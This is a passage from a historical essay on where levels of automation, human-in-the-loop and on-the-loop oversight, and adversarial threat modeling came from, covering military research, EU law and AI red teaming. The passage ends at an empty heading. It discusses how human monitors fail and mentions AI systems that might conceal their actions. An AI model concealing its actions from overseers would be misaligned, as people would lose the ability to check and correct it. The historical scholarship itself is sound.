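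The two sides are partly answering different questions. A designer can use the average result of laboratory experiments to predict that heavy automation will probably make failures harder to handle, but not to choose between level 5 and level 6 for a particular valve in a particular control room. Jamieson and Skraaning found the kind of prediction that choice requires unreliable. The levels seem more useful for describing a design choice than for making one.

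### Levels for AI agents

AI researchers have drawn up similar scales for general AI systems, and the clearest link is to the driving levels. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind cited the driving standard as an example of how shared levels can help people discuss progress and policy. They ranked autonomy from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent. They ranked capability separately, since a highly capable system can still be used as just a tool.

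In 2025, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington proposed five levels of autonomy for AI agents, based on whether the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. For example, if a coding agent changes files only after its user agrees, the user is an approver. Like Morris and her colleagues, they separated autonomy from capability, and they treated the level as something a developer chooses. They suggested that outside bodies could issue certificates stating an agent's level. Also in 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel described agents by four properties: autonomy, how much the agent can affect its environment, how complex its goals are and how many kinds of task it can do.

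An approver does almost the same job as the person at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5. The resemblance doesn't show that one came from the other, since a developer who wanted to stop an agent from deleting files could easily think of an approval button independently. The 2025 roles also leave out the distinction at the top of the 1978 scale between a computer that must report what it did and one that decides whether to report it. A user in the observer role can oversee an agent only if the agent's actions are visible. Levels 7 to 9 may be the most relevant part of the 1978 scale for anyone worried about AI systems that conceal what they do.

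The safety levels that some AI companies model on biosafety rules are a separate idea, because they rank how dangerous a model could be.

### How much the Navy's money explains

The ten-level scale has a documented link to a defense funder. ONR sponsored research on supervisory control for a stated naval purpose, and the scale appeared in a report written under a Navy contract. The link to AI is less direct, and some of it predates that contract. Sheridan and Ferrell had already presented *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators* (1969) at the main international AI conference, so AI researchers could have learned about supervisory control when its main problem was still signal delay.

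The ten levels are a poor fit for specifically military needs. The Navy needed to control a machine through a channel that carried little data, but so did NASA and the offshore oil industry. The levels do not cover who has the authority to give an order or what to do if an enemy jams the link, which a scale made for the military probably would have.

Ranking machines by how much they do without a person also has an earlier civilian origin. In *Automation and Management* (1958), James Bright of Harvard Business School ranked factory machinery on 17 levels of mechanization, from work by hand to a machine that anticipates the action required and adjusts itself to provide it. Bright was interested in how automation affected factories and their workers' skills. His ranking appeared twenty years before Sheridan and Verplank's, so the strong form of the claim fails for the general idea of levels.

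The idea of levels of autonomy has lasted in places that don't depend on defense money, including car companies and the FAA. They use it to describe how people share work with machines, but they don't seem to have kept any specifically naval assumptions.

The weak form of the claim is better supported, though the evidence is uneven. The Navy funded the work in which Sheridan and Verplank wrote down the most influential version of the scale, at a time when money for space teleoperation was scarce. Viteles's foreword is good evidence that military demand had earlier made the whole field of human engineering more prominent. It is harder to show that defense money made these ten levels more popular than competing scales, since the Pentagon's own drone planners used a different scale and NASA paid for the revision that spread this one.

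## Where human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight came from

The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" match levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but their history begins with engineers who needed an equation to describe a pilot. European data protection law came to require human involvement separately, by focusing on the person a computer's decision affects.

### The pilot as part of the machine

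A control loop measures what a machine is doing, compares that with what it should be doing, and corrects the difference. A pilot who moves a stick to bring a needle back to the center does the same job as a thermostat. To know whether the aircraft will be stable, an engineer therefore needs a mathematical description of the pilot.

Much of the early work on describing human operators was military. The British engineer Arnold Tustin published a model of gunners aiming a powered turret in 1947. *Dynamic Response Of Human Operators* (McRuer and Krendel, 1957), produced under an Air Force contract, describes how people follow a moving signal by eye and hand. *The Use of Man-Machine Simulation in the Design of Control Systems* (Geisler, 1959), a RAND paper, recommends simulations that combine people and computers to try out Air Force control systems long before anyone could build them.

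By 1967 "Man in the Loop" could serve as the title of a technical manual. Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, wrote it at General Dynamics as the tenth of 16 volumes for NASA. It explains how to put an astronaut into the control system of a booster rocket, using this equation for the pilot:

$$Y_p = K_p\, e^{-j\omega\tau}\, \frac{T_L j\omega + 1}{(T_n j\omega + 1)(T_I j\omega + 1)}$$

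$Y_p$ describes how the pilot responds to an error that swings back and forth at frequency $\omega$ (the $j$, the square root of −1, is used to represent timing). $K_p$ is how hard the pilot corrects for an error of a given size, and $\tau$ is the reaction delay, normally 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. $T_n$ is a further lag in the nerves and muscles. Pilots adjust how much they anticipate the signal, $T_L$, and how much they smooth it, $T_I$, to suit the vehicle. A delay of 0.2 seconds is about 3% of a swing that takes six seconds, but 20% of one that takes a second, so a pilot who can steady a slow vehicle may make the swings of a fast one worse.

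This is very close to what Edwards meant by treating people as components, but Smith thought people differed from other components because they look ahead to where the vehicle will be if nothing changes, and plan for that. Smith also observed that anyone on board gets command authority "by convention", and can end up with jobs an automatic system would have done well.

Smith considered two roles for the pilot. In one, the pilot replaces part of the automatic control and flies by hand, which Smith thought marginal at best. In the other, the rocket flies itself while the pilot monitors it and can interrupt or add commands. People now call the second arrangement human *on* the loop, but Smith called both "man in the loop". He also saw that a pilot who had only been watching could take over too late, because a person may need 15 to 30 seconds to adapt to a new control task. Lisanne Bainbridge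 made this difficulty famous in "Ironies of Automation" (1983).

NASA was a civilian customer, but Smith's references include at least five Air Force reports, one of them by McRuer and Krendel. The early engineering idea of a person in the loop can therefore be traced through military research, although the equation applies equally well to airliners and bombers.

### From a control loop to a decision loop

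The Air Force gave the loop a different meaning in its *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009). A task force on drones wrote the plan, and the service's civilian and military heads approved it that June, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009). One of its ten assumptions was that good command and control would allow "supervisory control ('man on the loop')" of drones. The planners used the phrase without explaining it, so their readers probably already knew it, and it may have originated elsewhere.

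The plan discusses people's role in the loop mainly in terms of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of combat by the Air Force officer John Boyd. Boyd held that the side that completes this cycle faster wins. The planners expected computers to cut the cycle to microseconds or nanoseconds by 2047. People would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions.

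They would also be able to override a drone or change its level of autonomy "instantaneously". Nobody can override a decision that takes a nanosecond, so a person can at most stop the next one or set limits in advance. The planners did want commanders to set the level of autonomy for each type of mission, as they set rules of engagement for troops. The planners left open whether machines should make lethal decisions at all, and wanted political and military leaders to settle the legal and ethical questions soon.

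The planners also wanted to save labor. Upgraded control stations would let one pilot and four sensor operators handle up to four aircraft when nothing dangerous was going on, and the planners hoped to cut the crews needed for transit flights by up to 40%. Civilian employers, such as trucking companies, could have the same motive. The need to decide faster than an enemy is a more military reason for moving people out of the loop, though stock traders have a similar need to act before their competitors.

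Writers on AI have not consistently distinguished "human in the loop" from "human on the loop". *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) traces human-in-the-loop systems to supervisory control, which the Air Force had called "man on the loop". A promise to keep a human in the loop may therefore mean that a person approves every action or that a person checks occasionally.

### How campaigners spread the terms

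Opponents of autonomous weapons did a lot to spread these phrases outside the military. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It quoted the Air Force's sentence about moving from "in" to "on" the loop, and sorted robotic weapons by whether the human was in the loop, on it, or out of it, which meant the weapon needed no human input.

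Human Rights Watch wrote that people "often" divided weapons this way, so it did not claim to have invented the categories. Some later sources, including LIMSWiki's *Human in the loop*, still attribute them to Bonnie Docherty's 2012 report for the organization. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, credited the report with sharpening a debate in which people had confused autonomous weapons with ordinary drones.

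The campaigners changed the terms as they borrowed them. The Air Force had applied them to many kinds of decisions, but Human Rights Watch applied them to selecting and attacking targets. It also didn't consider a human on the loop necessarily a safeguard, and counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was very limited. It cited a US system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. In practice that system has a human on the loop, who has about half a second to override it. Israel's Iron Dome has a human in the loop, but its operator has to approve a launch almost at once, so neither operator has time to think.

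### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is dated November 21, 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out. It avoids the loop phrases. An autonomous weapon, in the definition quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, is one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2013) worked out how the two vocabularies correspond:

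| *Losing Humanity* | Directive 3000.09 (2012) | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | Selects the targets or types of target |
| Human on the loop | Human-supervised autonomous | Can stop an attack |
| Human out of the loop | Autonomous (a term that also covers the supervised kind) | None is needed after activation |

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop or on it. At United Nations talks in 2018, the US government said that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that human judgment did not require manual control of the weapon.

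Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a stretch of desert for two hours and attack any enemy radar it finds. Nobody approves the attack itself, so in the campaigners' terms the human is out of the loop. The mission could still satisfy the directive if the commander understood the weapon and had good reason to think that only enemy radars were in the area.

The directive adds firmer rules to this flexible standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), operators must be trained, and the interface must be "readily understandable" to them. A weapon that can't complete an attack within its limits must break off or prompt for more input. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but a spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed this review. The deputy secretary can waive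 most of the review when there is an urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

The 2023 revision kept the standard of appropriate judgment and tied the use of AI to the department's ethical principles. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026, ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary that a rapid revision might weaken testing or commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

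Meanwhile, Congress was considering its own rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. The Senate committee's draft would write the phrase into law and require human supervision, a way to intervene in or end an attack, and a record of how the system selected its targets. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September, after the US strikes in Iran, warned that AI targeting might outpace human checks.

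### Meaningful human control

In 2013, Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed *meaningful human control* over individual attacks as a different standard. It argued that a machine should not apply force without human control, and that a person who presses a button in response to a computer's instruction, without understanding the situation, does not have enough control. The second point addresses the problem that *Losing Humanity* had found in its own categories, because it concerns what the person knows and has time to consider.

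The Pentagon's standard requires human judgment, which a commander can exercise hours before an attack and many miles away. Article 36 wanted human control over each attack, which would require the commander who sent the drone into the desert to know more about where and when it might strike. Critics can fairly object that "meaningful" is as vague as "appropriate".

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define meaningful human control in 2018 by setting two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, "tracing", requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who understands both the system and their own moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to monitor the system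 while it operates, so a self-driving car could meet both while its passengers sleep.

The idea of meaningful human control has since spread to writing about AI in general. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) starts its history of the concept with the Industrial Revolution and includes factory automation, in which engineers designed the logic beforehand and operators monitored the process. So some of the language of AI oversight comes from people who were trying to restrain the military, and its later users have given it a civilian history.

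### The right not to face a computer's decision alone

European data protection law approached human involvement from the standpoint of the person being judged. In 1974, *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan called SAFARI to link files on citizens through a single identification number. The scandal led to a data protection law in 1978. Under Article 2, no court could base a judgment of someone's behavior on an automated profile of their personality. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind computer results used against them.

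The European Union extended this approach in Article 15 of its 1995 data protection directive, which gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of things like their creditworthiness or performance at work. While drafting the directive, the European Commission warned that a computer's result could look so objective that a human decision-maker would give it too much weight. Aviation psychologists also worried that pilots would give too much weight to what their automated systems told them.

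Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, keeps the rule. It allows fully automated decisions in some cases, such as when a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

Military and engineering discussions of the loop are about who commands the machine, while data protection law is mainly about who may contest its decision. Someone who is refused a loan needs a reason and a person with the power to change the result, since a stop button is no use after the refusal has happened.

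### How the EU combined the two

In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Its members came from companies, universities and civil society. The guidelines listed "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements and described three ways to achieve oversight. Human in the loop meant that a person could intervene in every decision cycle, which the group considered impossible or undesirable in many cases. Human on the loop meant that a person could intervene during design and monitor the system in operation. Human in command meant that a person could oversee the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decide when to use it.

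"Human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" match the military phrases, but adding the design stage considerably changed the meaning of "on the loop", since operating a drone doesn't involve redesigning it. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, had already called for a "human-in-command" approach in 2017. The experts also listed autonomous weapons among their critical concerns, so they knew that debate, but they could have taken the loop phrases from engineers.

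A Commission white paper in 2020 replaced the phrases with examples. A person might have to approve the refusal of a welfare benefit before it took effect. The refusal of a credit card application might take effect at once but remain open to human review. A driverless car might have a stop button. The welfare and car examples are close to the military terms, and the credit card example comes from the data protection tradition.

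Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't use the loop phrases either, although researchers read them into the law, as in *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025). The article covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The act excludes AI used only for military purposes.

| Article 14 | What it provides | Which question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Who commands |
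| Paragraph 4(a)–(c) | Overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much | Who commands |
| Paragraph 4(d) | They can decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Who commands, though reversal can help the person affected |
| Paragraph 4(e) | They can stop it safely | Who commands |
| Paragraph 5 | With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Neither directly: it protects the person identified but gives them no right to contest |

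The article's stated purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but it gives nearly all its powers to the operator. People affected by a decision have to rely instead on Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives them a right to an explanation in some cases.

The two approaches can also work against each other. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that the GDPR's protection covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. If a bank has an employee click "approve" on each of the computer's refusals, it can argue that a human made the decision and that the applicant has no right to contest it under Article 22. A bank can still try this argument, although European regulators have said that token involvement doesn't count, and the EU's highest court held in 2023 that a credit score can be an automated decision if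 a lender relies on it heavily.

Wilson and colleagues also think the loop is the wrong metaphor for such decisions. A robot's sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to its motors, so a person can be inside a real loop. Information about a loan applicant comes from many sources, and the decision does not normally go back to those sources, so a loan officer who checks the result is at the end of a line. People who adopted the metaphor may also have adopted an engineer's assumption that the important person is the one at the controls.

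### Whether monitoring works

In March 2003, a US Patriot air defense battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and lacked the communications that would have given them a wider picture. In April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

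According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a person approved the first launch, but the second battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as its launchers were ready. The first failure happened with a human in the loop and the second with a human on the loop. The Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that the system had been largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Two accidents in a war with tens of thousands of allied flights can't show how often monitors fail, but they show that requiring a person's approval may add little if that person has only the machine's information.

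The legal scholar Ben Green reached a similar conclusion about government offices. In 2022 he reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of algorithms and found that people were mostly unable to provide that oversight. He also argued that such policies made things worse, because agencies could adopt flawed algorithms and then blame the person meant to catch the errors. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight worked before they used an algorithm. Green wrote before chatbots and AI agents were in wide use, so his review now mainly records what was known about older systems.

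In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed more than a hundred experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks and in cases where the AI was better than the person. Wilson and colleagues' inference that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes doesn't follow from this. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, a program 90% and the two together 87%, the pair does worse than the program but still better than the doctor. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a supervisor would catch a rare and dangerous action.

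More recent studies tested more directly how well people check a machine's advice. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors with training in AI diagnosed six cases with advice from a chatbot, which they were free to ignore. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, against 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors. The training didn't prevent the errors from lowering scores, though a trial this small gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

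Monitors may also lose the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22% of those they did without it afterwards. Other changes between the two periods may have contributed to the drop.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise its coding agent. New users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from in-the-loop to on-the-loop oversight by choice, to save time rather than to keep up with an enemy. Anthropic was studying its own product, and a count of interruptions doesn't show how many serious mistakes the users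 missed.

### How much of this is military

The evidence of military influence is stronger for the terms than for the law. Air Force research produced equations for the man in the loop. Air Force planners wrote of people moving onto the loop, and Human Rights Watch quoted those planners. The EU's experts used the same phrases with partly different meanings, and the legislators dropped them.

Only some of these ideas about oversight fit a specifically military need. The OODA loop assumes an opponent, and Directive 3000.09 is about responsibility for killing. But EU rules for ordinary machinery required emergency stops long before the AI Act.

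The French law of 1978 is a clear, independent civilian origin for the requirement that a person take part in a decision, so the strong form of the claim fails for human oversight in general. An equally clear civilian origin for the human on the loop is harder to find. Smith's rocket pilot had a civilian sponsor but relied on military research. In 1903 Frederick Taylor advised factory managers to delegate routine matters and deal only with exceptions, but he was writing about supervising people.

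Both arrangements have lasted in places that don't depend on defense money, including European law and commercial coding tools. The weak form of the claim holds for the vocabulary, which military research and planning did much to spread. It may also hold for Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which focuses on the operator at the expense of the person affected, as one would expect if lawmakers had inherited the idea of someone at a console. But the Act is modeled on EU product safety law, which mostly regulates manufacturers and the people who use their products, and that would have produced much the same article without military influence.

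## Where adversarial threat modeling came from

A *threat model* starts from the worry that somebody wants a machine to fail, whereas designers who set levels of autonomy or put a person on the loop mostly worry that it will make a mistake. Of these three concepts, the threat model has the clearest defense history in computing, beginning with a problem that ARPA's money had helped to create.

### Hostile programs

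Time-sharing, which Licklider's office funded, let many people's programs share one computer at the same time. According to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), MIT's system had to stop one program from overwriting another, but few people there worried about users reading each other's files. In 1967 Bernard Peters, representing the National Security Agency (NSA), told a computer conference that programs "must be considered to be hostile". He expected an enemy because he had secrets to keep: the NSA protects the government's classified communications. ARPA had paid for MIT's more relaxed system, so defense money did not by itself make researchers expect an enemy.

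That year a defense contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on a mainframe it also used for a classified aircraft project, and the Pentagon found that it had no policy on such sharing. A Pentagon official asked ARPA to form a task force, and ARPA gave the job to the director of IPTO, its office that funded AI. The task force produced the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually called the Ware report after its chairman, Willis Ware of RAND. Members came from the NSA, the CIA, defense contractors, universities and Chemical Abstracts Service, which indexes chemistry papers.

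The task force considered accidental leaks as well as deliberate penetration. Its imagined attacker might tap a telephone line, misuse a legitimate account or take a job inside the organization. The task force concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which everyone had a security clearance and worked at a guarded terminal, but not an open one that uncleared people also used. It recommended building security into new systems from the start, having a technical body certify each one, and labeling users, terminals and files to match the military's classification scheme. A user with a Secret clearance could then read Secret files but not Top Secret ones.

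The list of threats was less plainly military than the labels. The task force noted that companies with proprietary information had the same vulnerabilities, and it took much of its account of subversion from a 1967 paper by Petersen and Turn on information privacy. Ware's *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls* (1970), from the same year as the report, suggested that the government might have to regulate commercial data banks, whose operators might not care what their clients did with personal files. These sources show that the people who wrote the Pentagon's threat list were also thinking about credit records, but they don't give the list an independent civilian origin, because Petersen and Turn worked at RAND too.

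The Air Force's need was more pressing because its Military Airlift Command wanted one computer for both unclassified and secret missions. The command moved mostly unclassified cargo but sometimes flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews (Lipner, 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*). Major Roger Schell, whose division had sponsored McCandlish's experiment with simulated fingers, commissioned a panel to work out how this could be done. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's answer.

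Anderson's adversary was a *malicious user*, someone authorized to use the system who writes a program to take control of it. He wrote that commercial designers had assumed a benign environment and dismissed deliberate takeover as unrealistic. The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data or another program against a list of what its user may do. The monitor had to be tamperproof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyze completely. The panel applied these requirements to a Honeywell operating system and found that the system suspended some of its checks while running its own supervisory code, which contained at least 200,000 instructions.

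The panel was skeptical about *tiger teams*, groups that tried to break into a system to test it. Every known tiger team had succeeded, but Anderson thought a failure would have proved little about the system's security, since a better team might still get in.

Participants disagreed about how much the first report mattered. In a message about the report, also titled *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, Ware (2000) credited it with launching computer security in the Defense Department and eventually elsewhere. Anderson's panel thought it had missed its intended impact and might even have done harm, because its criteria were necessary but not sufficient. Both had a stake in the question, since Ware was judging his own work and the panel was asking for a new program. MacKenzie and Pottinger found no sign of an immediate response to the report.

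### The Orange Book

By the late 1970s the Pentagon was moving from building secure systems to evaluating commercial ones. Stephen Walker, the official in charge, wanted to put the evaluation center in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. When he told Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, about the plan in August 1980, Inman pounded his desk and said, "I will never let that happen." His outburst was partly for show, because he had already agreed with Walker's boss that the center would go to the NSA, where it opened in 1981.

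Adversarial threat modeling could realistically have developed at a civilian institution instead. In December 1972, the Bureau and the Association for Computing Machinery held a workshop on controlling access to computers, and Reed and Branstad edited the results as *Controlled Accessibility Workshop Report*. But even there, one contributor, Clark Weissman, had just served on Anderson's panel.

The NSA's center issued its evaluation criteria in 1983, and the Department of Defense (1985) made them a standard. People called them the Orange Book after the color of their cover. Schaefer, one of the contributors, describes the aim in the memoir *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* as "graded degrees" of protection, in seven classes.

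| Division | Classes | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| D | D | None: the system offers minimal protection |
| C | C1, C2 | Users decide who may read their files, and at C2 the system also records what users do |
| B | B1, B2, B3 | The system enforces classification labels, whatever users want |
| A | A1 | Engineers also use formal methods to show that the design fits a model of security |

The NSA's center expected companies to start at C2 and move up to higher ratings. A RAND report for the Pentagon's computer security program had analyzed the needs of civilian agencies and businesses and proposed a rationale for selling them trusted systems, but the businesses weren't interested in labels. By 1990, according to Lipner, only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above, compared with 12 evaluations at C2, and the center had adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". The Naval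 Research Laboratory found that a message system built on the labeling rules was almost unusable. An international scheme replaced the Orange Book after 1999.

Lipner, who sat on Anderson's panel, calls the high-security effort a failure. He thinks there is a stronger case that the Orange Book pushed companies to include the C2 features, which are now ordinary.

He may underrate how far mandatory controls spread. Android phones use SELinux, which the NSA developed, to enforce rules that an app can't switch off. But Android uses these rules to confine apps, not to separate Secret information from Top Secret.

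### Red teams

A *red team* plays the adversary and looks for weaknesses. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the color to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian war game of 1812 with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, say that the US military coined the term and that red stood for the Soviet Union. Both accounts may be right, since the US military could have applied the older color convention to a new enemy.

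These histories are not fully independent. Gillespie and colleagues draw on Micah Zenko's book *Red Team*. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper on the mental health of people who test AI, cites Gillespie and colleagues. A review of Zenko's book, NDU Press' *Red Team*, warns that he uses the term more broadly than is normal.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) uses RAND's archives to compare two rival simulations of the Cold War. Two divisions of RAND built them in the mid-1950s, when the Air Force funded it. The mathematicians wanted players whose behavior they could put into the tables of game theory, and their players used nuclear weapons several times. In one round both superpowers opened with hydrogen bombs, and a player representing the Middle East then occupied them. The social scientists built a more realistic game in which players felt responsible for their moves,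 and none of them used a nuclear weapon. MIT and the State Department adopted the social scientists' model. The Air Force had funded two very different ideas of how an adversary behaves, so its money can't explain either in any detail.

Later military red teams were just as varied. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) counted devil's advocates and independent advisers as red teams, along with people who attacked computer systems. Its longest-running example was a Navy program, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for ways the Soviets might threaten American missile submarines. The Navy's analysts worked from physics and paid little attention to Soviet habits. In other cases, the board worried that red teams would imagine an enemy who thought as they did.

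RAND tried to break into early time-sharing systems for the government before 1967, and Anderson complained about tiger teams in 1972. Majumdar and colleagues credit the NSA with bringing red teams into computer security in the 1980s, which may be right about the name, but the practice is older.

AI companies widely adopted the term "red teaming" after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and that summer over 2,000 volunteers tried to get harmful output from chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker conference. WTOP's *America 250* (2026) presents the practice as a Cold War tactic that spread from the military to cybersecurity and is now moving into AI safety.

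The work of AI red teaming often has a different origin from the term. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, compare it to content moderation on social media. Both deal with nearly the same harms, from hate speech to self-harm, and in both cases companies hand much of the work to outside contractors. Anthropic, for instance, once hired several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make a chatbot "behave badly". The people interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of AI red teams, described their work in different ways. Those at outsourcing firms described simulating an adversary, one participant saw a likeness to internet content moderators, and another thought of red teams as security guards.

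Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI companies for using red teams to find flaws in finished models, when red teaming began as a way to challenge assumptions before anyone built anything. The criticism is useful, but the history is selective, since tiger teams also attacked finished systems. Anderson's objection to tiger teams may be more serious for AI. If testers spend a month on a chatbot and find nothing, its developers still don't know what a better tester would find.

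### Wiener's enemy pilot

In "The Ontology of the Enemy" (1994), the historian Peter Galison examined the idea of the adversary in an earlier project, Norbert Wiener's wartime work on anti-aircraft fire. Wiener was an MIT mathematician who later founded *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. An anti-aircraft shell takes many seconds to reach its target, so a gunner has to aim at where the plane will be. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to predict that position from the plane's recent path. They assumed that a pilot under fire, limited by the aircraft and by human reflexes, would swerve in statistically regular ways.

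To make the prediction, they had to treat the pilot and aircraft as a single self-correcting system. Galison argues that Wiener then came to see the Allied gunner the same way, and eventually the human mind. In his account, cybernetics modeled people on a cold, calculating enemy who was hard to tell from his machine. Galison grouped cybernetics with game theory and operations research as "Manichean sciences", which study a contest with a cunning opponent, and he thought the later meaning of cybernetics stayed tied to the war.

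David Mindell showed in *Between Human and Machine* (2002) that engineers had studied feedback for decades before Wiener, in telephone amplifiers as well as naval guns. Andrew Pickering objected in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) that leading British cyberneticians such as Ross Ashby and Grey Walter came from psychiatry and brain research, where there was no enemy pilot. Wiener also refused military work after the war, but this is weak evidence about his ideas, just as the AI founders' low opinion of their sponsor is weak evidence about theirs. Given Mindell's and Pickering's work, Galison's account is good on how Wiener got to cybernetics but weaker on what cybernetics had to assume.

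Wiener's work is also hard to treat as an origin of threat modeling because his method worked only if the pilot kept flying as pilots had flown before. A pilot who knew about the predictor could have changed his habits to defeat it, and the mathematics made no allowance for that. A modern threat model usually starts by assuming an attacker who studies the defense. Wiener's pilot fits better into Edwards's account of people as components.

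### Spammers and altered pictures

Spam filters had the same weakness as Wiener's predictor. A filter learns from old messages and assumes new ones will be similar, but spammers change their wording to get past it. In "Adversarial Classification" (2004), Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues at the University of Washington treated this as a game in which each change to a spam message reduces its sales. They calculated the spammer's best disguise and then the filter's best response to it. In their tests this filter did far better than an ordinary one, although they assumed each side knew everything relevant about the other.

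Spam is a civilian problem, but the paper acknowledges a grant from the Office of Naval Research (ONR) as well as a Sloan fellowship, and its abstract lists counterterrorism among the possible uses. As with Bromberg's physicists, the grant shows who helped pay for the work, but it doesn't establish that the idea of treating the spammer as an adversary came from the Navy.

The best-known finding about attacks on neural networks comes from a paper that lists no defense funder. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google, New York University and the University of Montreal were studying how networks represent images. They reported that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make a network misidentify it. The same year, Battista Biggio and colleagues, mostly at the University of Cagliari, published related work on evading classifiers, including ones that detect malicious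 files. They acknowledged support from the regional government of Sardinia and Germany's Humboldt Foundation.

DARPA announced its program on the problem, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in 2019. By then researchers had been proposing and breaking defenses for several years. GARD funded more of that work and shared testing tools, but it wasn't the source of the idea, which was already six years old.

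Cryptography is harder to classify. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder, working at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, designed ways for computers to identify each other, assuming that an intruder could read, alter or replay any message. A few years later Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, with support from DARPA and the National Science Foundation, turned this intruder into the standard mathematical model of an attacker. The academics had also inherited a rule from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in a French journal of military science in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

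Microsoft's version of threat modeling began with commercial software. In 1999 two of its engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, sorted threats to its products into six kinds, including impersonating someone else and gaining unauthorized powers. None of the categories in their list, known as STRIDE, concerns security clearances. But Lipner later joined Microsoft and helped create the development process that made threat modeling routine there, so at least one person connects the Air Force panel directly to the commercial practice.

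### What AI companies use now

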